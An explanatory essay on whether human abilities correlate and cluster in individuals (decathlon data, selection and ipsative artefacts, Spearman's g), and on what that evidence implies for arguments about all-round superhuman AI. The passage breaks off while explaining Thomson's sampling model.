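# Does Broad Competence Concentrate in Single Individuals? Human Evidence and What It Implies for All-Round Superhuman AI

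## The question, and the statistics needed to answer it

People differ in how well they reason with numbers, write, play an instrument or repair an engine. Psychologists have long asked whether people who are excellent at one thing are excellent at most things. The question now matters for AI too, because some people expect a single AI system to surpass human experts in every field, while others reply that even the most capable humans excel in only a few. To use human evidence in this debate, we first need to know which claim about humans it supports, and people tend to confuse at least three.

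The correlation claim is that individuals who are better in one field tend to be better in others. The joint-top claim is that the individuals at the very top of one field are also at the very top of others. The capacity claim is that one individual can have expert-level competence in many fields at once. A forecast that one AI system will outdo the experts in every field is primarily a capacity claim about a machine.

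Athletics shows that the correlation claim can be true when the other two are false. *Performance trade offs and individual quality* (Walker and Caddigan, 2015) compares the personal bests of 611 male American college athletes in the ten decathlon events, which include sprints, hurdles, jumps, throws and a 1500-metre race. In all 45 pairs of events, athletes who did better in one tended to do better in the other, even where physiology would suggest a conflict, as between sprinting and endurance. So the correlation claim holds for these athletes. But the joint-top claim fails, because the fastest sprinter in the world is not also the best shot-putter or the best miler. The capacity claim also fails at the standard of a world final, since nobody reaches that standard in all ten events. It is true at the standard of a decent college team, which plenty of decathletes reach in every event, so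 a capacity claim has to specify what counts as expert.

The claims also need different evidence. Estimating a correlation takes data on many people, and we can infer little from it about any one of them. A single well-documented case is enough to establish the capacity claim, and a thousand narrow experts do not refute it, because they may never have tried to be broad. The capacity claim can also be true when the joint-top claim is false. For example, someone could be the twentieth-best in the world in each of ten fields and the best in none.

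### Correlation, spread and rank

The BMJ's *Correlation and regression* defines correlation as an association between two quantitative variables, assuming that one goes up or down by a fixed amount for each unit increase in the other. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which is +1 when the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. In Walker and Caddigan's data, r ranged from 0.2 to 0.84, and the 1500 metres correlated most weakly with the other events, except the 400 metres.

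To compare a throw in metres with a run in seconds, statisticians put both on a common scale. The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of scores is: it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When scores follow the familiar bell curve, about 68 per cent of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. Dividing each person's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives a standard score, z, and r is the average over all the people of the product of their two standard scores:

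r = (1/n) Σ z_A z_B

Someone above average on both A and B, or below average on both, adds a positive amount to the sum. Someone above average on one and below average on the other subtracts from it. If everybody improved by the same amount, r would not change, so r does not measure how good anyone is in absolute terms. For example, a class of beginners can have the same r as a class of masters.

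A correlation also depends on the group in which it is measured. In *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*, Brazilian national-level decathletes resemble the American students, with 100-metre results that correlate at 0.73 with the long jump and at 0.46 with the 1500 metres. But in *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, Careau and Wilson (2017) analysed 1,369 elite decathletes and heptathletes over 6,418 competitions and found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running.

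A percentile shows a person's rank in a group, not how far their score is from other scores. Someone at the 90th percentile scores above 90 per cent of the group. On a bell curve, one standard deviation above the mean is about the 84th percentile, two is about the 98th, and three is about the 99.9th. Going from the mean to one standard deviation above it crosses about 34 percentile ranks, but the equally large step from two to three crosses only about two. Percentiles therefore make differences among people at the top look smaller, and the joint-top claim is only about those people.

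Variance is the standard deviation squared, and researchers often describe a correlation by r², the share of variance that two measures have in common. LibreTexts' *Interpretation of r squared* explains it as the proportion of variability in one variable that its linear relationship with the other accounts for. As the University of Illinois' *Coefficient of Determination* points out, a correlation of 0.7 gives an r² of 0.49, or about half. At that correlation, the best guess for someone two standard deviations above average on A is 1.4 standard deviations above average on B. That is a drop from roughly the 98th percentile to the 92nd, and actual scores vary a good deal around the guess. "Accounts for" is meant statistically here, since A may cause B, B may cause A, or good schooling may cause both.

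### Differences between people, and facts about one person

A share of variance describes how people differ from one another, not what makes up any one person's ability. MedlinePlus, a health-information site of the US National Library of Medicine, warns that heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, does not indicate what proportion of the trait is determined by genes. Similarly, if a common factor accounts for half of the variance in a set of test scores, it does not follow that half of anybody's ability is general. If every runner had identical lungs, lungs would account for none of the variance in running times, even though nobody could run without them.

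Correlations can be misread in a similar way. Naefgen and Gaschler (2022), in *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, borrow an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Among many typists, the fast ones also tend to be the accurate ones, because some people are good at typing. But a single typist followed over many sessions makes more errors when typing faster. Both correlations are correct, but neither can be substituted for the other, because the first compares different people and the second compares the same person on different occasions.

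*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the pattern of mental test scores across people can differ from the pattern within one person over time. In the study, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties did nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory on about a hundred separate days. Across people, the scores showed the usual clear general factor (g), which summarizes the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The researchers then checked whether each person's good days on one task were also good days on the rest. They used an index that would reach 3 if all nine tasks shared equally in one common dimension. The index was 2.93 between people and 2.08 within persons, and the within-person figure fell to 1.06 once they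 removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. With those trends removed, the between-person pattern predicted one person's daily ups and downs no better than that person's own average did on almost every task.

Differences between people and changes within one person sometimes follow the same pattern. Naefgen and Gaschler describe work by Brose and colleagues, also on 101 young adults over 100 sessions, in which the factors that predicted who had better working memory also predicted the days on which a person's working memory was better. Schmiedek and colleagues' result is evidence that we cannot infer how one person's mind is organised from how people differ from each other. It is not evidence against the capacity claim, because daily fluctuation is very different from what someone could learn in twenty years.

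A positive correlation across people can even sit on top of a real trade-off in each of them. Walker and Caddigan show how with a small model. Let some bodily trait, such as the mix of muscle fibres, help one kind of performance and harm another, with effects β₁ and β₂ of opposite sign. Let general "quality" (training, diet, health) help both, with effects α₁ and α₂. If quality and the trait vary independently, and everything is in standard units, the correlation between the two performances is

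r = α₁α₂ + β₁β₂

In one of their cases, the correlation between the two performances is +0.33, even though raising the bodily trait by half a unit lifts one performance by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. This trade-off, with effects of +0.4 and −0.4 per unit, contributes −0.16 to the correlation, while shared quality contributes +0.49. An observer would correctly see good and bad all-rounders among these athletes, but a coach who changed that trait in one athlete would improve one performance and worsen the other.

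Like the single typist, a single machine has a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but no one can calculate a correlation between its abilities without comparing it with other machines or tracking it as it changes.

### The selection artefact

A study can miss real trade-offs, and it can also find false ones. One of the most common causes of false trade-offs is studying only people who have met some standard.

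In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are good at skill A, half are good at skill B, and being good at one is unrelated to being good at the other. So 25 people are good at both, 25 only at A, 25 only at B, and 25 at neither. A school admits everyone who is good at at least one of the skills.

| | Good at B | Not good at B |
|---|---|---|
| Good at A | 25, admitted | 25, admitted |
| Not good at A | 25, admitted | 25, turned away |

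Of the 75 pupils who get in, 50 are good at A, and half of those are also good at B. The other 25 are not good at A, and all of them are good at B, because the school would otherwise have rejected them. The correlation between the two skills is therefore −0.5 in the school, although it is zero in the population and no pupil has given up any of one skill to get the other. A teacher who knew only these pupils would wrongly conclude that talent for A comes at the expense of talent for B.

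Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients as his example. A patient without diabetes must have come to the hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. Diabetes can therefore seem to protect against gallbladder disease among patients, even when the two are unrelated in the general population.

With graded scores, the effect can turn a substantial positive correlation negative. Suppose two abilities follow bell curves (technically, are jointly normal) and correlate at 0.5 in the population, and a study keeps only the top tenth of people by combined score. Within that group, the correlation is about −0.33. Walker and Caddigan write that discarding all but the top performers is guaranteed to produce a negative correlation. That is slightly too strong, because if the population correlation is 0.8, the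 same top tenth still shows about +0.2. Selection also creates a false trade-off only when strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. If the study instead picks the top tenth on one ability alone, a correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.23 but stays positive.

Careau and Wilson's elite athletes passed a bar of roughly that kind. Decathletes and heptathletes are ranked on total points, so a great throw can make up for a slow run. Careau and Wilson interpret the trade-offs as real constraints on the body, and they found a similar opposition between throwing and running in how performance changes with age. They may well be right, but the entry bar would push the correlations among such athletes downward whatever their bodies were like. To distinguish the two explanations, we need more than the sign of a correlation. We need to know how people got into the sample, and preferably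 to have data on those who did not.

### The fixed-total artefact

Scoring can also create a false trade-off, even when nobody is left out of the sample. If each person's scores must add up to the same total, a higher score in one area means a lower combined score in the others. Hours in a day really are limited this way, so anyone who spends more of them on the violin has fewer for everything else. But in a questionnaire or statistical analysis, the fixed total may be only a product of the scoring method.

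Personality tests are the textbook example. Many use a forced-choice format, in which people pick which statement in a block describes them best, because this makes it harder to claim every virtue. In the traditional scoring described in *A Deep Learning-Based Latent Trait Model for Forced-Choice Personality Assessment*, the statement a person ranks highest in a block earns one point, the lowest loses one, and the others earn nothing. Each block therefore sums to zero, and so does the whole test, which means nobody can score high on every trait or low on every trait, whatever they are like. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

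The size of the artefact follows from a short calculation. Let there be K scores, each with variance v, and let r̄ be the average correlation between them. The variance of their sum is

Kv + K(K − 1) r̄ v

If the sum is the same for everyone, its variance is zero. Setting the expression to zero and solving gives

r̄ = −1/(K − 1)

*The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same formula. The average correlation is −1 for two scores, −0.25 for five, and about −0.03 for thirty. It depends only on the number of scores, whatever abilities or traits they measure. Even five skills that rise and fall together almost perfectly across people will average −0.25 once each person's scores have to add up to the same total.

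Using more scores brings the negative average correlation closer to zero, but it does not recover each person's overall level, which the scoring removed. If one pupil has 90 marks in each of five subjects and another has 40 in each, subtracting each pupil's own average leaves both with five zeros. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) simulated forced-choice tests to see whether a newer statistical model could recover people's overall levels from their choices. When all the statements pointed in the same direction, as they must if the test is to resist faking, the scores stayed partly ipsative even with thirty traits. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), which applies forced-choice tests to language models, rejects simple counts of choices for the same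 reason, that they do not allow valid comparisons between respondents.

Researchers can create the artefact without any questionnaire, by removing each person's overall level before they look for trade-offs. The motive is reasonable, since general quality can mask a trade-off, as in the model with muscle fibres. Walker and Caddigan applied a common method to their decathletes. They computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the ten events that captures as much of the variation as possible, subtracted from each event what that sum predicted, and correlated the remainders. The correlations between throws, jumps and runs were now almost all negative, although the raw correlations in the same 611 athletes were all positive.

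To find out how much of this was real, Walker and Caddigan ran the method on 2,500 simulated data sets with known correlations. Its estimates were too low by 0.11 on average. A rival method, which correlates two events while holding the other eight constant, gave estimates that were too high by 0.10. After correction for the bias, most of the decathlon correlations were very small. The correlation between the 100 metres and the 1500 metres was −0.07, and the strongest negative correlations, between the 400 metres and the throws, ranged from −0.12 to −0.14. Walker and Caddigan advise against citing even these as evidence of a trade-off in the body. The "quality" they had subtracted probably included some of the physical traits that make a person good at many events, and those traits are part of all-round ability.

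## Arguments about AI that lean on human ability

Writers on AI have used human ability to argue both that one system could outdo the experts in every field and that no system could. Few cite test scores or correlations. Most rely on simpler facts, such as that people can learn almost anything or that nobody is good at everything. Each argument needs a reason why the fact should also apply to a machine.

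### People as a yardstick

Some of the best-known statements define advanced AI by comparing it with humans. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition repeated in a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala. Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, compares the machine with "humans" instead of the best human brains, but still puts it far ahead in "virtually all domains of interest". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in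 *The Adolescence of Technology* as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.

These definitions make a capacity claim about a machine and use people only as a yardstick, so they don't rely on any of the three claims about people as evidence. Amodei's bar is a composite of the top performers in each field rather than any actual laureate, since someone with a prize in chemistry rarely writes extremely good novels as well. The fact that no human is the best at everything is therefore no objection to such a definition.

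A definition also does not show that the thing defined can exist. Bostrom draws a conclusion from his that depends on breadth:

1. A superintelligence would be much better than people in practically every field.
2. Inventing is one of those fields.
3. So a superintelligence would be much better at inventing, and would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

This works only if the exceptions allowed by "practically" do not include inventing. Bostrom recognizes that machines can be superhuman at some tasks without being broadly capable. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he notes that bats beat people at interpreting sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic. A separate argument is needed to establish whether one system could combine such strengths.

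### Learning anything and knowing everything

Yudkowsky offers one. In *General intelligence* he compares humans with another species, and in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) he extends the reasoning to machines:

1. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees, and human brains are only about three times as large.
2. Yet humans learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees do, including many for which they have no instinct.
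3. So some set of factors, present in human brains and absent from chimpanzee brains, adds up to one very widely applicable capacity for learning.
4. There is no strong reason to think that humans have as much of this capacity as a mind can have, so a machine could have more.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed, although their ancestors did neither.

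General intelligence in this sense is something that people have and chimpanzees lack, whereas g describes differences between people. If everybody had the same amount, it would contribute nothing to g, like the runners' identical lungs. Correlations between test scores therefore neither confirm the argument when they are high nor refute it when they are low. The argument relies on a version of the capacity claim, which is about what a person is able to learn. The examples support something weaker than the full claim, because a population can cover thousands of fields even if each member covers only one or two. No one person designs the aircraft, builds the submersible and smelts the metal for both.

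Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended human generality in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award who was then leaving Meta, had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The reply comes to this:

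1. Given enough time, memory and data, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can learn anything computable.
2. Human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.
3. So both are general in principle, although any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

Even if all of this is right, being able to learn any field is different from being able to know every field at once. The capacity claim is about the second ability, and assuming "enough time and memory" ignores the limits that might make it false. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) raise a similar objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

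Hassabis also argues that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, have invented chess, science and the 747. That is good evidence that people can learn things evolution did not prepare them for. But these too are achievements of many people, so they do not show how much one person can know. Hassabis was also not describing current AI systems, which he called "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence at Davos in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

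### Specialists and trade-offs

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that an all-round superhuman machine will never exist. The argument in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can match, but it is dim in other ways.
2. No design can be optimal in every dimension, so every mind makes trade-offs.
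3. So a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist does.
4. So no single machine will do everything people do better than people do it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also favour specialists, for somewhat different reasons:

1. Evolution fitted people to a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.
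2. No learning method is best for every problem, and a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each.
3. So a system that concentrates on one task will typically beat a system that also has to cover unrelated ones.
4. So AI research should aim for specialists that learn quickly, and should not ask the same AI to fold proteins and laundry.

Kelly denies the capacity claim for people, saying that humans do not have general-purpose minds. Goldfeder and colleagues deny it too, and invite anyone who disagrees to ask an average educated person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ordinary people are experts at everything, but it does not establish a limit on machines.

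Kelly's last step has a gap, because the specialists that beat the all-round mind need not be human. Suppose a machine divides 1,000 units of some resource equally among 50 fields, and matching the best human in a field takes 10 units. A specialist machine that put all 1,000 units into one field would beat the all-round machine there, but the all-round machine, with 20 units in each field, would still beat every human in all 50. Kelly can rule this out only if human experts are close to the best that any mind could do. He asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence, but asking this doesn't show that they are, and Carlsen's weakness against computers suggests that in chess, at least, humans are far from the limit.

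The premise about infinitely many tasks has a similar problem, because human occupations are numerous but finite, so each one's share need not shrink to zero. An equal division also assumes that nothing learned in one field helps in another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can hurt when they compete, an effect called negative transfer.

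The claim that no method is best for every problem comes from the "no free lunch" theorem. It says that any two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally. For coin flips, that means every sequence is equally likely, so a thousand heads in a row would tell us nothing about the next flip. No one could learn from experience in such a world, whether human or machine. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet uses a simple rule to show that generality can be cheap in a world with patterns. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

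(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

A specialist that always assumes a 73 per cent chance of heads will always bet on heads. On a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, it is right 73 per cent of the time, and Laplace's rule does almost exactly as well after the first few dozen flips. On a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the specialist is right on 7 per cent of flips, while Laplace's rule soon reaches about 93 per cent. Medicine and law are not coin flips, and covering both might require considerably more resources, but the theorem does not establish how much more.

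LeCun's disagreement with people who expect all-round superhuman AI is also smaller than the podcast remark suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", along with useful tasks that humans cannot do. They explicitly do not require it to master all human tasks together. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will eventually "surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". The remaining dispute is mostly about whether one system would do this, and by what route.

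### Arguments that are not about individual people

François Chollet, an AI researcher, addresses the correlation claim most directly. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accepts that the no free lunch theorem does not describe the problems our universe actually presents, and argues from g instead:

1. Scores on different intelligence tests correlate, which gives rise to g.
2. These tests contain only tasks that people can do.
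3. Results in running, swimming and basketball throws would correlate too, and would yield a general factor of physical fitness. Yet the fittest human could not cope on the surface of Venus.
4. So g does not show that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense.

Chollet gives examples of the limits of human thinking. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a plane, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to in four.

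This is a good argument against treating g as proof of unlimited breadth, but not against a machine that outdoes people across the range of human tasks. Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency at learning as an upper limit. In a later post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further gains eventually become marginal. Such a ceiling would matter for this debate only if people were already near it. Even then, a limit on how efficiently a mind learns from experience would not limit how much experience it gets or how many fields it covers.

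Eric Drexler questions whether we should be picturing a mind at all. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, traces the usual picture of superintelligence to an idealised model of human decision makers. The alternative can be put in three premises:

1. Developers build AI systems to perform particular tasks, which Drexler calls services.
2. Such services can come to cover human tasks thoroughly, including AI research itself.
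3. So AI as a whole can become general without any single agent that does everything.

In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in the phrase "artificial general intelligence", and that agents are products of this technology, not its centre. His argument is about how AI development will be organised and does not rely on any of the three claims about people. He does not claim that one broad system is impossible.

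The boundary between one system and a collection of systems is also unclear. Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI can consist of several interacting models. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that one AI might match a protein-folding specialist if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. If a user sees one assistant that can do everything, but a hundred specialised models do the work behind it, Drexler could call it a set of services and Amodei could call it powerful AI, even if they agreed on every fact about how it performs.

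The economist Robin Hanson bases his argument on knowledge. In the debate he and Yudkowsky began in late 2008, he treats competence as a large stock of separate parts, so a single insight is unlikely to improve everything at once. This view bears on the capacity claim because it implies that breadth has to be acquired piece by piece. That is a reason to expect slow progress towards an all-round system, but it doesn't show that one system could not end up with all the parts, unless we add a premise about storage or interference.

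### From a correlation to unlimited breadth

Abilities go together in people, but that doesn't show that a mind with enough of whatever underlies them would be good at everything. In an imaginary population, everyone takes a one-year course in each of twenty fields. People differ only in how quickly they learn, so the best student in one course is the best in all of them, and every correlation is +1. Yet nobody can hold more than three fields at expert level, because learning a fourth pushes out one of the others.

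In a second imaginary population, everybody is an all-rounder, well above the expert standard in all twenty fields. People differ slightly within each field, but these differences are unrelated across fields, so every correlation is zero.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, comes close to making this mistake. Hoel had compared mental abilities to sliders that mostly work against each other, so that raising attention might lower memory. The reply objects that human abilities tend to correlate positively. But as the muscle-fibre model showed, abilities can correlate positively across people and still trade off within each person.

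An argument from the correlation to an all-round machine needs a premise about what causes the correlation. The cause must be something that a designer can increase beyond the human range, and it must keep helping as the number of fields grows. A general learning process might meet both conditions. Good childhood health could also make test scores rise together, but it would not qualify. Studies of far transfer, which test whether training in one field improves performance in a distant one, would help distinguish such causes. So would studies of people who become expert in a second field, if they measured whether the first expertise suffered.

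We would also need to know that the cause operates in machines, and Chollet gives a case where it did not. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell noted that human chess draws on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Someone who plays well therefore probably has abilities that are useful elsewhere. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, using methods that carried over only to similar board games. Deep Blue lacked the link between chess and other abilities that holds among people. Factor studies of AI models now look for such links in newer systems.

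### From rare all-rounders to a limit on machines

Chance alone could make all-rounders rare, even among billions of people, so their rarity does not justify the opposite inference, that something about minds must prevent them. Suppose that one person in a thousand becomes an expert in any given field, and that expertise in one field makes expertise in another neither more nor less likely. One person in a billion would then be an expert in three given fields, or about eight people in a world of eight billion. For four given fields it would be one in a trillion, so there would probably be nobody, even though the fields do not conflict. An engineer who could deliberately give a machine expertise in each field would not have to rely on chance to combine them.

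Yudkowsky uses similar arithmetic to explain why people differ so little. If a biological adaptation needed ten parts, and half the population carried each, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. So complex mental machinery has to be nearly universal in a species, and even John von Neumann, the mathematician often cited as the smartest person of the twentieth century, had a brain of the standard human design. If this is right, comparisons between people cover only a small part of the range of possible minds.

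Yudkowsky therefore argues that human variation sets no bound on other minds without some further assumption. He gives the example that we could not have inferred that no human would walk on the Moon from the fact that the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets. His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself, which no person could do starting from scratch. The Go example is weaker evidence about broad competence because it shows a machine exceeding the human range in only one field. The chimpanzee example does involve many fields, but it compares a lone animal with a species that has thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

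Broadly competent people may also be rare because people have too little time for a second field, or no reason to take one up. The inference from people to machines holds only if the abilities themselves interfere with each other. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, gives a hypothetical example in which two minds with scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) on three kinds of intelligence combine into one mind that scores only (21, 21, 5). If combining abilities always lowered scores this much, Kelly would be right. The post assumes this loss for the sake of argument and does not measure it.

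Even a real conflict in people might not apply to machines. The reply to Kelly and Hoel lists several biological limits on the human brain: a larger head has to fit through the birth canal, a larger brain uses more energy and gives off more heat, and much smaller neurons would start to fire at random. None of these would constrain a computer in the same way. A conflict that came from learning itself would be a much better reason to expect a limit on machines. This could happen if, for instance, new knowledge had to overwrite old knowledge in any finite memory.

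To find out which kind of conflict exists, if any, researchers would have to follow the same people as they take up a second field. Just counting the experts who have two fields isn't enough, and it also invites the selection artefact. With machines, researchers can test this more directly by training one model on two fields and comparing it with two models trained on one field each, while keeping the total size and amount of training the same. If the combined model did worse for many pairs of fields, and the gap did not shrink as models grew, that would support Kelly and LeCun's group on trade-offs. To support Kelly's stronger conclusion, the gap would also have to be large enough to put the combined model below the best humans.

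## Mental test batteries and the general factor

How much we can infer about a single mind from correlations between human abilities depends on what causes those correlations. Most of the evidence comes from mental test batteries, which are sets of short tests of abilities such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial reasoning. Scores on the tests in a battery nearly always correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. Few psychologists dispute the finding, but after more than a century they still disagree about its cause.

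### Spearman's schoolchildren and the one-factor model

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He had tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school that mostly trained pupils for Harrow. One test used a single-stringed instrument to find the smallest difference in pitch that a child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. At the preparatory school, Spearman compared the results with the boys' examination marks and with a ranking of their musical ability. These were the correlations:

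| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations were positive. Surprisingly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics than with the ability to tell two notes apart. Spearman concluded that all these activities depend on one common function and on something specific to each, in proportions that vary from one activity to another.

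In the form psychologists now use, a person's standard score on test j is

x_j = λ_j g + s_j + e_j

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, and λ_j, the loading, is the correlation between the test and g. The term s_j is the part of the score specific to that test, and e_j is error, such as a lucky guess or the effect of a bad night's sleep. If g, the specific parts and the errors all vary independently, two tests have only g in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

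r_jk = λ_j λ_k

Two tests with loadings of 0.7 therefore correlate at 0.49.

We can use this to check whether one factor is enough. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If one factor is enough, the three products should be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. For the four school subjects in the table, the products are 0.53 (classics with French, English with mathematics), 0.52 (classics with English, French with mathematics) and 0.47 (classics with mathematics, French with English), which is close to what one factor would produce.

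Even when the model fits perfectly, people can have quite uneven profiles. With loadings of 0.7, one person's scores on two tests differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, while two randomly chosen people's scores on the same test differ by about 1.1. The average difference within a person is therefore about 70 per cent as large as the average difference between people, although some of the difference within a person is measurement error.

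Error also makes correlations too low, and Spearman devised a correction for this. It divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. To test the idea, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, and the corrected figure was

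0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) = 1.00

This was the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands.

When Spearman applied the correction to the children's results, the element common to the sensory tests appeared to coincide completely with the element common to the measures of intelligence. The data were too limited to support this conclusion. The main results for pitch came from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons, and with a sample that small, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.85. One of the corrected correlations was 1.04, which is impossible for a true correlation. Spearman was more careful about individuals, noting that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually and that a correlation is a measured tendency, which allows for such cases.

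### Group abilities and g from different batteries

Spearman's own marks also showed that one factor did not fully explain the correlations. The element common to two Latin papers correlated at 0.86 with the element common to two French papers. Squaring this gives 74 per cent, so about a quarter of the variance in each common element was not shared with the other. Later researchers repeatedly found the same thing with larger batteries. For example, two spatial tests usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several separate primary abilities, but his tests of them also correlated with each other.

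The usual compromise is a hierarchy. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span. The middle level contains about eight broad ones, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised ability (accumulated verbal knowledge), visual perception and speed. The general factor, g, is at the top because the broad abilities also correlate with one another. This hierarchy allows for both a good all-rounder and someone with a strong ability tilt, such as mathematical ability well above verbal ability.

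In a typical battery, g accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. This figure is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. If K tests all correlate at r, their first principal component accounts for a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

When 20 tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first principal component accounts for 43 per cent of the variance in standardized scores, compared with 5 per cent if the tests did not correlate at all.

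Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task...*, calculated correlations among an unusually wide range of 62 tasks. Of the 1,891 pairs, 98 per cent correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.41. The few negative correlations averaged only 0.07 in size. Even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. The first component accounted for 45 per cent of the variance. Each participant did only six to eight tasks, chosen at random, so each correlation comes from a different subset of people. Erceg and colleagues caution that this design may have affected the shape of the component results. The design alone could hardly have produced so many positive correlations.

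The general factor, g, depends little on which tests are used, as long as they are varied. In *Just one g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a g factor from each of three batteries taken by the same 436 adults, and the correlations between these factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. In a 2008 follow-up with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, the correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving a battery of four similar puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. Many psychologists take this consistency as evidence of a single underlying ability, but other mechanisms can produce the same result.

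### What could make the scores correlate

Spearman eventually suggested that every task uses a single resource, a kind of "mental energy", and that people differ in how much of it they have. Later candidates for this resource include processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind), brain size and the efficiency of neurons. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) agrees that such factors play a major role in intelligence, but points out that psychologists do not generally accept any of them as the single cause of g. If such a resource exists, being good at one task does not make anyone good at another, because both abilities come from the resource. Practising vocabulary would improve spatial reasoning only if it increased the resource.

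**Sampling.** The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small processes, and a person's strength in each is unrelated to their strength in the others. Each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random, and the score is the sum of their strengths. On average, 60 per cent of the processes used by one test will also be among the 60 used by another, so two tests share about 36. Their correlation is the number shared divided by the number each uses:

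36 / 60 = 0.6

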